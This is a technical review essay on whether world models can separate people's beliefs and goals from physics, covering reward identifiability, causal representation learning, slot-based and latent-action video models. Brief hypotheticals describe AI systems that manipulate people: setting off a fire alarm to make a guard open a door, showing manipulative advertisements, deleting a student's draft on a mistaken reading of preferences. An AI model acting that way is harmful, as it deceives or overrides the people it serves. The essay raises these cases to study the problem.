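People regularly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that no one could learn them from observation alone. The remaining question is which assumptions would be enough.

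The usual assumption in machine learning is that people choose better actions more often and make mistakes at random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can fail, using the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes only random mistakes can't tell whether the student underestimated the work, as actually happened, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias also leads to errors. An observer who thinks the student overvalues immediate pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an AI system trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

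Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out planners that change arbitrarily from one task to the next, but not the malicious guard, who can be consistently incompetent at every door. So they also assumed either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal. They tested both versions on simulated agents with known biases, such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, in a small grid. A neural network learned to imitate the agents' planning, and the researchers used it to infer the agents' rewards from their behaviour. Learning the bias could give better results than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this worsened the results far more than learning the bias improved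 them. A better network might close the gap, so the result reflects the planners available in 2019 more than the assumptions, though the version that relies on known goals would still need someone to supply them.

Even an observer who knows the planner exactly can't fully recover the goals. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result for a noisily optimal planner in a known environment. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and build a new reward:

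r′(s, h) = r(s, h) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, h) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here h is the person's action and γ is the weight on future rewards. The new reward produces the same behaviour as the old one, so no amount of data can separate them.

This matters for factoring because the formula contains P, the physics. Suppose one guard values an open door at 1 and the effort of lifting the latch at −0.5. If the latch works nine times in ten, getting up is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to him, and staying put is worth 0. A second guard is indifferent to the door but enjoys working the latch, which is worth 0.4 to him. (This is the formula with γ = 1 and Φ equal to 1 for the open door and 0 elsewhere.) The two guards behave identically. Then the latch wears out and works only four times in ten. Getting up is now worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 to the first guard, so he will probably stay in his chair, while the second guard keeps getting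 up as before. A model that had given the first guard the second guard's goals would therefore mispredict him after this change in the physics.

Knowing people's goals makes their beliefs easier to recover. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a serving player who earns 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. With that reward fixed and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can estimate what the player believes about the effects of each choice. The same approach works for the guard who loses 3 by opening to a stranger and 1 by leaving a colleague outside. If he always minimises his expected loss and he opens the door, he must be at least 75 per cent sure that a colleague knocked.

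Mistakes can be informative too, if the observer knows what kind they are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing which one they prefer. But an observer who mistook the optimist for a rational person would draw the wrong conclusions about the risk or the reward.

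The remaining option is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She might want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he holds a better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action through different calculations. Someone who could read Alice's mind as a program would see which inputs she used, but they would also have to know that the variable labelled "Bob's behaviour" really represented Bob's behaviour. Someone who reads a neural network's activations has the same difficulty, and the activations show at most how the network represents Alice's goals, which may be inaccurate.

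### When the wrong split causes trouble

Accurate prediction is therefore no evidence that a world model has correctly separated people from physics, or beliefs from goals, because wrong splits predict equally well on the same kind of data. A wrong split does no harm until the guard or the latch changes, or until a researcher edits one part of the model and relies on the rest.

Holeček and Lisý argue that a strong opponent will also deliberately seek out the moves for which the other side's model is most wrong. They suggest that in Battleship, an agent whose model averages over past opponents might guess the enemy fleet's position from how earlier fleets happened to line up with its own. A single unexpected miss could then make the rest of its planning worthless. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the problem to AI systems. Since behaviour only partly determines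 an agent's internal world model, the paper examines what range of actions the agent might take once conditions change.

This problem matters most when a system acts on what it thinks people want. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up to the Occam's razor paper, points out that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, not to predict behaviour better. The prediction score therefore doesn't show when the attribution is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, with no assumptions about the planner, whatever an AI system does, some reward function that fits the person would make its regret (the reward lost compared with the best course of action) at least half the worst possible. They also describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and infer from the resulting sales that people like the product. In the door example, an AI might discover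 that setting off the fire alarm always makes the guard open the door. It could model him as wanting to open the door when the alarm rings, or as being fooled by the alarm. Both models predict an open door with the same probability, but only the second gives the AI a reason not to set off the alarm.

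## What extra data makes the separation recoverable?

A recording of one guard at one door is consistent with many explanations of what the guard caused and what the latch caused. Recordings made under different conditions may rule out some of these explanations. *Causal representation learning*, a branch of machine learning, studies when that works. It tries to recover the hidden variables behind raw data such as pixels, and the causal links between those variables.

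### Why ordinary footage is not enough

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that when independent hidden factors generate the data, it is impossible without further assumptions to learn variables that each track one factor. There are infinitely many ways to scramble the factors so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the overall probabilities stay exactly the same. A model built on the scrambled variables therefore generates the same data as the true model.

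For example, suppose a guard's readiness r and a latch's stiffness l vary independently, each following the same bell curve centered at zero. Define u = (r + l)/√2 and v = (r − l)/√2. These also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Since r and l can be calculated from u and v, a network that uses u and v can predict every frame as well as one that uses r and l. But raising u to make the guard readier also stiffens the latch.

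Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the well-separated models without labels for the true factors. Their theorem covers a learner that sees only unlabelled samples from one source, so it leaves open what a learner could do with footage from many guards and many doors.

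### Changing one mechanism at a time

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, propose an assumption that would make such footage useful. They treat the world as a product of mechanisms, each of which gives the probability of one variable given its direct causes:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

They assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and that knowing one gives no information about another. A small change in the data, such as a move to a similar place, should therefore usually alter only a few of the factors in this product. Their example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, but the effect of altitude on temperature is much the same in both. If a model instead predicts altitude from temperature, both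 of its factors have to change between the two countries.

This idea extends straightforwardly to minds and physics, though Schölkopf and colleagues do not apply it there. Putting different guards behind the same door changes the human mechanism but not the latch, and sending the same guard to different doors does the reverse. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) distinguishes these two kinds of variation, in causes and in mechanisms, and treats both as cases of sparse change.

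Suppose a corridor camera films two guards and two latches. With the first latch, the first guard's door opens on 90 per cent of knocks and the second guard's on 45 per cent. With the second latch, the first guard's door opens on 60 per cent. Would this footage separate model A, in which the guard causes all the failures, from model B, in which the latch does?

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
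| First guard helps | 0.9 | 1 |
| Second guard helps | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| First latch works | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second latch works | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Prediction: door opens for the second guard with the second latch | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models fit the footage and make the same prediction for the pairing that nobody has filmed. Multiplying every guard's figure by some number and dividing every latch's figure by the same number leaves all such predictions unchanged. The footage is therefore enough to predict what happens when one known guard replaces another, but not to determine which model is right. Which model is right still matters to someone who plans to train the first guard to help every time, because model A predicts that the first door will then always open, while model B predicts that it will open nine times in ten.

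Footage of an unusually good guard or latch can show which model is wrong. If a third guard gets the first door open on 97 per cent of knocks, model B is wrong, since no guard can open the door more often than the latch allows. If a third latch lets the first guard's door open on 97 per cent of knocks, model A is wrong, since no latch can open the door while the guard stays in his chair. Varying the guards can refute only model B, and varying the latches can refute only model A.

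### What the theorems assume and deliver

Many results in this field promise to recover the hidden variables "up to permutation and scale". If z is the list of true variables, the learner obtains

ẑ = PDz

where D multiplies each variable by some non-zero number and P shuffles their order. Each learned variable then corresponds to exactly one true variable. But nothing in the result identifies which of them is the guard's suspicion or what its units are. The multiplier can also be negative, so a higher value might mean less suspicion. Someone still has to name the variables, perhaps with a few labelled examples.

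Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove a result of this kind for linear systems. Each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and the observations are a linear mixture of the hidden variables, x = Bz. The learner sees an undisturbed baseline and other environments, each of which holds an unknown set of variables constant. For every pair of variables, one environment must hold the first constant but not the second, and another must do the reverse. The noise must also come in two settings, with a different ratio between them for each variable. Under these conditions the data determine the causal graph, the variables, the mixture and which variables each environment disturbed, all up to permutation and, where it applies, scale.

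The number of environments only has to grow with the logarithm of d, the number of variables. For example, six environments can be enough for 20 variables, because there are 20 ways to choose three environments out of six, so each variable can be disturbed in a different set of three. If each environment disturbed only one variable, the number of environments would have to grow in proportion to d.

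In the door example, the condition on pairs would fail if the company fitted a new latch every time it hired a guard, no matter how many doors it filmed. Hiring a new guard also isn't the kind of change the theorem describes, because the new guard still responds to knocks, though differently. A night with nobody on duty would fit, because it holds the guard's action constant.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows for changes like that. Mechanisms can shift without breaking, several at once, and the learner doesn't need to know which ones shifted. The observations can be any smooth, reversible function of the hidden variables. But the theorem requires more environments, and they must differ from each other in enough independent ways. For three variables in a chain, such as belief → action → door, one of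 its conditions alone requires nine environments.

Its guarantee is also slightly weaker. The learner obtains the complete causal graph, but each variable may be mixed with its "surrounding parents", the direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. In the chain above, belief doesn't act on the door directly, so the learned action would be free of belief. The door has no effects in the chain, so the condition holds trivially and the learned door variable could include some of the guard's action. The chain is only an analogy, because the theorem requires variables that range over all real numbers, and the guard's action has only two values, lifting the latch or staying put.

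Varied behaviour can take the place of varied environments. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns many "skills" on its own, each a policy that moves it through state space in a different direction. They assume that an ideal observer could tell from two successive states which skill the agent was using, that the skills cover every direction, and that the changes of state have a particular statistical form. Under these assumptions, the agent's learned features φ match the true state s up to a linear transformation, φ′ − φ = M(s′ − s). The matrix M can mix variables, so one feature might combine the guard's position with the latch's. A linear probe could still read either position, but changing that one feature would alter both.

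In Reizinger and colleagues' theorem, the skills belong to the learner, which knows which one it is using and trains them to be easy to tell apart. A learner that watches a crowd of guards with different habits can do neither, so the crowd doesn't offer the same diversity.

### What coping with change proves about an agent

These theorems describe what a learner could recover from suitable data. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead start from an agent that already copes with change, and ask what it must have learned. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have had a different treatment, and has to judge their risks without trial and error.

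"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" shows that if an agent makes the best decision under every one of a large set of changes to its environment, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its payoff, except in some finely tuned cases. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to its regret (the lost payoff) when the regret is small. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions.

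The proof uses the point at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether the guard's door will open. Before each bet, it is told that someone will make the guard lift the latch with probability q and keep him in his chair otherwise. If the latch always works, the agent should switch from "shut" to "open" when q passes 0.5. If the latch works nine times in ten, it should switch at 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The switching point therefore shows how reliable the agent thinks the latch is, which distinguishes model A from model B even though each bet is only "open" or "shut".

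Dealing successfully with millions of different people does not show that an AI system has separated people from physics. The theorem requires interventions on every relevant variable, and a change of person alters only the human ones. The agent also has to know what has changed. If it is told only which of 500 guards is on duty, it can bet as well as possible by storing an opening rate for each guard, without working out how much of that rate is due to the guard and how much to the latch. To force the agent to represent beliefs as well as actions, the changes would also have to include people being misinformed.

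Even a complete causal model in this sense need not have separate parts. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, and that someone could extract it by asking the agent for enough decisions. Their result doesn't show whether the guard's beliefs are stored in separate neurons, or whether a researcher could edit them.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose decisions affect the environment, such as an AI that knocks. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be extended to these agents, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that does this.

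### People adapt to the latch

The assumption of independent mechanisms is least reliable where people are involved. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Richens and Everitt conclude from this that assuming independent mechanisms amounts to assuming that no agents helped produce the data.

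The second guard, for instance, might give up on stiff latches. With the second latch, his door would then open on perhaps 20 per cent of knocks instead of the 30 per cent both models predicted. A learner that modelled the guards and latches as fixed would have to attribute the shortfall to chance or distort its other estimates to fit.

A possible remedy is to model how the guard acts on his beliefs and goals. His habits change with the latch, but this may not, provided his beliefs include how stiff the latch is. The learner then has another hidden variable to recover, the guard's belief about the latch, and needs data in which that belief changes but the latch doesn't. For example, someone could tell the guard that the latch has been repaired when it hasn't. If he then gets up more often, although the latch works no better than before, the change in his behavior comes from his belief, not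 the latch. Ordinary footage might contain few such cases, because people's beliefs about the things they handle every day are usually accurate.

Real changes also seldom affect only one mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues say only that *small* changes *usually* leave most mechanisms unchanged. A guard who transfers to another building gets a new latch, new visitors and a new supervisor on the same day. Theorems that allow several simultaneous changes, such as Ng and colleagues', apply to footage of this transfer only if other transfers combine the changes differently.

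### When is an action an intervention?

Recovering the right variables still doesn't guarantee correct predictions about what happens when someone acts on them. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B. She asks Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A won't change. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again until the result matches her prediction.

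If an action counts as an intervention only when its results match the model, no experiment can refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that several reasonable-looking rules for matching actions to interventions jointly lead to this circularity. Researchers can avoid it by deciding beforehand that certain actions change only one variable. In the door example, they could agree that replacing the guard counts as changing only the human mechanism. If the latch then seems to work better, they have to reject the model instead of blaming the experiment.

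The choice of variables can cause failures too. In a simplified example, average heart disease equals twice a person's LDL cholesterol minus their HDL cholesterol. A model that uses only total cholesterol can match the observed data perfectly, and it predicts that raising the total by 1 raises heart disease by 0.5. But heart disease rises by 2 if the increase comes from LDL and falls by 1 if it comes from HDL. A learned variable for "the guard's trust" might similarly combine trust in the visitor's badge with trust in the visitor's intentions, so editing it would have no single correct effect.

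Jørgensen and colleagues show that such failures are possible even when a theorem guarantees recovery up to relabelling and rescaling, and even when every environment in the training data changed a single variable. A later action might change several variables at once. Ruling this out requires assumptions about everything anyone might do to the system, which training data can't supply. Identifiability is still useful, because they also show that the recovered model makes valid predictions under a suitable rule if every possible action changes only one variable. But an edit to a model's human component needs its own test, even when the training method is backed by a theorem.

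### From simulations to a robot arm

Much of the experimental evidence comes from simulations. Ng and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data, and Richens and Everitt extracted causal models from simulated agents in randomly generated environments. Reizinger and colleagues used standard simulated control tasks, including some in which the agent saw only pixels.

In *CausalWAM*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply their approach to a physical robot, using world action models, which learn from demonstrations both to predict video and to choose a robot's movements. Predicting video of a robot stacking blocks requires information about the whole scene, including the tablecloth, while choosing its movements requires information about only the blocks and the gripper. Cheng and colleagues prove that a model can fit the demonstrations perfectly while letting the tablecloth influence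 its movements. If the model must also use as few hidden variables as the true process, then under some technical conditions the variables that drive its movements contain exactly the information that drove the demonstrator's. This needs no interventions or changes of environment, but it recovers the relevant variables only as a group, within which individual variables may still be mixed together.

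In a simulation with 20 hidden variables, four of which determined the action, the method recovered the relevant four almost perfectly. For robot tasks, Cheng and colleagues added a component to Nvidia's Cosmos 3 model that directs the action system's attention to a few parts of the image. Average success on 17 simulated kitchen tasks rose from 24 to 43 per cent, although four tasks got worse. A real robot arm stacked cubes in most of its 50 trials with the modified model, and in fewer than half with the unmodified one.

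These gains don't show how much the separation itself contributed. The comparison model lacked both the added component and the pressure to use few inputs, and the modified model kept its original route from the full image to the actions. A further test is more informative. The modified model succeeded 71 per cent of the time on the four kitchen tasks where it did best. It still succeeded 60 per cent of the time when the action system saw only the selected parts of the image, compared with 25 per cent when it saw the same number of randomly chosen parts.

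CausalWAM's split also differs from the one between minds and physics. It separates the physical facts a demonstrator responds to, such as where the cubes are, from the rest. Trained on the guard, it might learn that he reacts to knocks and faces and ignores the wallpaper, but it would have no separate variable for who he believes is at the door. Cheng and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it can't isolate single variables, as precise interventions would require.

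## Do video models built from objects set people apart from things?

Engineers can build some separation into a network instead of hoping that it emerges from training. In one popular design, the network represents each video frame as a fixed number of vectors, called slots, and is trained so that each slot describes one object. If one slot described the guard and another described the latch, a researcher would know where to find each and could perhaps change one without changing the other.

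### How slots divide a picture

Most of these networks use slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. The network first converts the frame into a grid of features, with one vector for each small patch of the picture. It begins with a set of starting slots and repeats four steps, often three times:

1. It scores every slot against every patch, using a learned measure of how well they match.
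2. For each patch, it converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If a patch on the guard's sleeve scores 3 with one slot and 1 with the only other slot, the first gets 88 per cent of the patch and the second gets 12 per cent.
3. For each slot, it averages the features of all the patches, weighting each patch by the slot's share of it.
4. It uses this average to update the slot.

Researchers say the slots compete, because a slot can gain a larger share of a patch only if the others lose some of theirs. The slot that took most of the sleeve now matches sleeves better, so it will probably take more of the jacket in the next round. How the slots divide the picture depends on what the network has to do with them during training, such as redrawing the picture or predicting the next one, because nothing in these steps defines an object.

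In a video, the slot that describes the guard in one frame should also describe him in the next. A simple method is to start each frame with the previous frame's slots. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Latent Action World Models*, instead let each slot draw on its own values in all earlier frames, and their predictions were much worse when they used the simple method. Donninelli and Panizon (2026), in *GOLeWM*, start every frame with the same learned vectors and train each slot to pick out similar-looking content every time. This suits their tasks, where the same few objects appear in every video.

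### Predicting the next slots

A dynamics model takes the slots from recent frames, along with the robot's action, and predicts the slots for the next frame. GOLeWM's version first combines information across slots, so that the prediction for a block can depend on the rod pushing it, and then combines information over time. It outputs a change to add to the current slots. To plan, the system predicts the slots that many possible action sequences would lead to, and favours the sequences whose predicted slots are closest to those of a goal picture.

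GOLeWM succeeded 92.9 per cent of the time on average across four simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position. LeWorldModel, a related system that describes the whole scene with one vector, averaged 79.8 per cent. GOLeWM also learns a whole-scene vector, which allows a closer comparison. Planning with that vector succeeded 83.1 per cent of the time, so the slots seem to help.

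FIOC-WM, which Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025) describe in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, divides things further. Each object i has constant properties cᵢ, such as colour, mass and friction, and changing properties dᵢ, such as position and velocity. Leaving out random noise, the changing properties follow

dᵢ′ = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σⱼ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

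where a is the robot's action and the sum covers only the objects that are interacting with i at that moment. The network also learns which objects interact and when. A policy can then break a long task into interactions, such as arm with kettle, then kettle with stove. Feng and colleagues report that this made learning more efficient than with other world models on simulated robot tasks.

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) asked whether planning works better because the slots match objects. They used the C-JEPA family of models. The full version hides some slots during training and predicts them from the others, to encourage the model to learn interactions. The researchers kept the dynamics model and planner the same and supplied slots from different stages of the slot encoder's training. In the block-pushing task, planning success correlated at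 0.96 with a standard measure of how well the slots separated the objects.

Good planning is still weak evidence that a model separates objects well. With a well-trained encoder, the simplest model succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time. With an older encoder, whose slots split objects into fragments and mixed them with the background, the same model succeeded 74.7 per cent of the time. That rose to 85.3 per cent when Nazirjonov and colleagues added the hidden-slot training and readings of the robot's own position. Every model they tested failed when an object's shape changed, however well it separated the objects, because a new shape responds differently to a push.

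### What a person's slot might contain

The block-pushing tasks contain no people. The closest equivalent is the pusher, but the planner chooses its movements, so the model never has to predict them. The slots still show how cleanly this method separates an actor from the things it acts on.

Donninelli and Panizon trained linear probes on each slot in the block-pushing task. Probes on the pusher's slot recovered the pusher's position with a correlation of 0.999, but also the block's position, at 0.873. Even the background slot, which hardly varied, gave the block's position at 0.884. Some of the overlap may arise because the pusher tends to be near the block, so the position of one helps predict the position of the other. Whatever the reason, replacing all of a guard's slot might also change what the model represents about the latch.

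Slots also don't necessarily distinguish an agent from its surroundings. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) add a separate code for the static background, which they expect to contain the layout of the environment and the agent's own body. That makes sense for generating images, since a robot's view of its own body may hardly change from frame to frame, but it groups the scene's only decision-maker with the walls.

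Donninelli and Panizon's probes test for position and angle, and Wang and colleagues' probes test for the positions of several agents. Neither set tests for beliefs or goals. A guard walking towards the door probably wants to reach it, so a probe could seem to detect his goal when it was only detecting his direction. A better test would use two videos that end with the same frame, with earlier footage showing that one guard likes to let visitors in and the other avoids them.

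GOLeWM's slots would fail this test because the network computes them from each frame alone. Identical final frames therefore produce identical slots, and the dynamics model uses at most the last three time steps. No probe could recover from such a slot what the guard saw a minute ago. Wang and colleagues' slots depend on earlier frames too, so they could hold this information if training made it useful.

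FIOC-WM could store a lasting goal among an object's constant properties, since these can affect how the object moves. Beliefs are harder to represent because the model's interaction term uses the other object's actual position. If somebody has moved the guard's keys without his knowledge, the model would need to keep their old position somewhere in the guard's own state and use that to predict where he looks, which the formula allows but does not encourage.

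### Tests borrowed from infant research

Researchers can also test for goals without examining the network's internals. Infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations, and a video model's prediction error can serve as a similar measure of surprise. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) applies this measure to V-JEPA, which learns by predicting missing parts of videos. The measure compares the model's predicted representation with the representation of what actually happened, in physically possible and impossible scenes.

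*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) is a test of this kind for reasoning about agents, which are simple shapes moving around a grid. In each episode, eight introductory scenes show how an agent behaves, and a final scene either fits that behaviour or conflicts with it. In one task, the agent keeps going to the same one of two objects, which is always in roughly the same place. Then the objects swap places. A model that has learned the agent's preference should predict a new path to the usual object, while a model that has learned only the path should predict the old path, which now leads to the other object.

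Two of the other tasks are especially relevant to factoring. In one, a new agent appears, which resembles replacing one guard with another, and the model should make no strong prediction about which object the new agent prefers. In the other, walls enclose the preferred object, and the model should no longer treat it as unlikely that the agent will go to the second-best one. This task requires reasoning about both physics and psychology. The remaining tasks test whether the model predicts that agents will take efficient routes and will fetch a key only when a barrier makes it necessary.

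The neural networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested did not show infant-like reasoning. In *AGENT*, Shu and colleagues (2021) found a similar weakness with a separate benchmark. Their neural model, ToMnet-G, did worse than BIPaCK, a model with built-in physics, in almost all conditions, and the gap was especially clear when the test scenes differed most from training. The comparison favoured BIPaCK, which needs an accurate 3D description of the scene that a network working from ordinary video would have to learn. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) also used explicit psychological assumptions.

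These results are too old to show what current video models can do. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests preferences and intentions but not beliefs, though *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) cites a 2024 benchmark that includes them. Even a model with a perfect score, and so the right expectations about an agent, might not store the agent's preferences in a slot, or anywhere else that a researcher could edit separately.

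### Inferring actions from video

A robot's world model usually learns from recordings that include the robot's commands. Security footage has no such labels for what the guard decided to do. A latent-action model makes up for this by learning its own labels, using two networks:

- The inverse model takes two successive frames and produces a short code for whatever changed.
- The forward model takes the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame.

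The two train together, and the only goal is to make the predicted frame match the real one. Packing the entire second frame into the code would be an easy shortcut for the inverse model, so designers limit how much the code can hold. For example, they may allow only a small set of values or penalise codes that carry a lot of information.

A limited code is best used for changes that the forward model can't predict from the first frame. Suppose the guard is standing where two corridors meet, and a cup is falling from a table beside him. The forward model can learn how cups fall, so the code doesn't need to describe that. But the frame may not show whether he will go left or right, so the code needs one bit for that, which works as a label for his choice.

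However, being unpredictable is different from being chosen. If the guard always goes left, the forward model can learn that too, and the code no longer needs to include it. The forward model then contains both his habit and the physics, which is the entanglement that Holeček and Lisý describe in games. And if the latch sticks at random, the code has to encode whether it stuck, even though nobody chose that.

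The code roughly takes the place of h, the human's action, in the formula for the guard. The forward model then resembles the environment component, P(s′ | s, a, h). The guard's policy, π, is missing, so forecasting requires codes from another source. The code also reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to represent goals, because during training the inverse model has access to what the guard did next.

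### Camera movement and other false actions

If the camera pans left while the guard stands in front of a blank wall, he moves right in the picture as if he had taken a step. Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*. The change in a scene depends on the agent's action and on everything else that varies, such as the camera, the background and other moving things. Different combinations of these can produce the same pictures, so video alone can't always show which change came from the action.

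This is a serious problem for ordinary footage. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* that the meaning of an "action" is less clear there than in a game with known controls. A street scene has many moving things, and nothing marks one of them as the agent.

In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this unwanted change gets into the code. They used simulated robots that run or hop in front of unrelated videos, and froze either the robot's motion or the background's to compare how strongly the code responded to each. The background accounted for 76 per cent of the combined response in LAPO, a model with one code for the whole scene, and 40 per cent in LAOM, which predicts learned features instead of pixels.

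Their own method, Agent-State LAM, cut this to 9 per cent. It compresses each frame into a small vector before inferring any action, and trains the compression so that each vector can be matched to its own frame among nearby frames of the same video. The robot's pose helps with this matching, but its colour and the scenery don't help much because they look nearly the same in all of those frames, even if they have shifted position. When Xie and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover the hopping robot's real actions from the codes, the error was 16.55 for LAPO, 2.70 for LAOM and 1.14 for Agent-State LAM. Using a small vector without the frame-matching task gave an error of 3.32, so compression alone didn't solve the problem.

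Xie and colleagues also applied the inferred actions in a different scene. They converted the codes from one video of a robot arm into commands for a separate video model, which started from another picture. In their example, the arm moved onto the pot as it had in the original video.

The "agent state" in this method is the robot's physical pose. The same training would probably not capture a person's goals. A guard's wish to keep strangers out, like the colour of his uniform, stays constant over a few frames, so it wouldn't help distinguish one frame from the next, except where it affected how he moved.

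Nam and colleagues' method, OTF-LAM, uses some labelled actions as well as video. It first learns a vocabulary of small visible changes, such as an edge shifting or a patch rotating, and combines them into one code. A second network then learns from 32 labelled recordings how the codes relate to real actions. With codes of the same size, the better version of OTF-LAM recovered the actions much more accurately than LAPO. The vocabulary also transferred fairly well. When they trained it on a walking robot and used it on a running one with a different body, the error rose by 49 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a version that described each change as a whole. But they don't claim that the method recovers the real causes, and it relies partly on the labels to pick out the agent.

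### A separate code for each entity

A single code becomes impractical when several people act at once. If four people can each take five actions, the code has to distinguish 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Wang and colleagues' system, FLAM, gives every slot its own code, so each code needs to distinguish only five actions. The inverse model infers a slot's code from all the current slots and that slot's next value. The forward model predicts the slot's next value from all the current slots and that slot's code. Including the other slots lets the system account for interactions, such as a passenger who moves because the car does.

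FLAM learns its slots and codes together, so the slots tend to follow things that move independently, whatever they look like. Wang and colleagues compared it, at the same total code size, with Genie and AdaWorld, which use one code for the whole scene. The table gives the similarity between predicted and real frames in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means the squared error is ten times smaller. The ceiling is the score when the image encoder compresses and redraws the real frames, with no prediction.

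| Videos | FLAM | AdaWorld | Genie | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents in a grid | 56.5 | 24.0 | 33.9 | 56.5 |
| Bigfish, a video game | 30.8 | 30.3 | 28.5 | 34.4 |
| Real driving footage | 19.7 | 18.1 | 16.0 | 21.7 |

The advantage is large in the grid and small in Bigfish. All three systems infer their codes from the real future frames before predicting those frames, so the scores measure how well the codes describe what the agents did, not how well a system can forecast what they will do. A model that received the player's real actions, but no codes, scored only 23.9 on Bigfish. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the game's other moving things, whose unpredictable motion the codes help capture.

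FLAM also matched slots to agents fairly well. On a scale where a perfect one-to-one match scores 1, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.81 and 0.85 for two models that learned their slots before learning how things move, and about 0.3 for random vectors. But the slots represent independent movement, which isn't the same as a separate mind. When two of the four agents always acted identically and FLAM had three slots, it put those two in the same slot. Two guards marching in step might also share a slot, even if only one of them knew the route.

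Another experiment also shows that a model's prediction accuracy reveals little about how well it separates agents. Wang and colleagues gave the inverse model every slot's next value and the forward model every code. The predictions were about as good as before, but the system tended to put several agents in one slot because training no longer pushed it to keep them apart.

With FLAM, a user can give one entity new codes to generate a different future, but the other entities keep their codes from the original video. If the user makes one driver swerve, the driver behind still receives the code for what they did when nobody swerved. The forward model may adjust the outcome, since it takes all the slots as input, but FLAM lacks the human component needed to determine how a driver who notices the danger would respond.

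### Which grades of separation do these methods reach?

| Method | What it separates | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| GOLeWM | objects | positions and angles are readable, but not confined to the right slot |
| C-JEPA family | objects | good slots cover whole objects, but planning scores don't establish a grade |
| FIOC-WM | objects, and their constant and changing properties | the parts are separate by design, which doesn't establish a grade |
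| OTF-LAM | kinds of visible change | actions are readable with the help of labels |
| Agent-State LAM | a robot's pose from its surroundings | pose and actions are readable, and some movements transfer to new scenes |
| FLAM | things that move independently | positions are readable, and movements are separately editable in examples |

These grades apply to bodies and movements. For beliefs and goals, the evidence doesn't yet establish even the lowest grade, readable. FLAM comes closest to a useful split between people and their environment because a user can change what one entity does while the model still predicts the rest of the scene. But the user is changing the person's action rather than a belief or goal. To learn what a guard would do if he thought a burglar was outside, the user would first have to work out his response and then enter it as a code.

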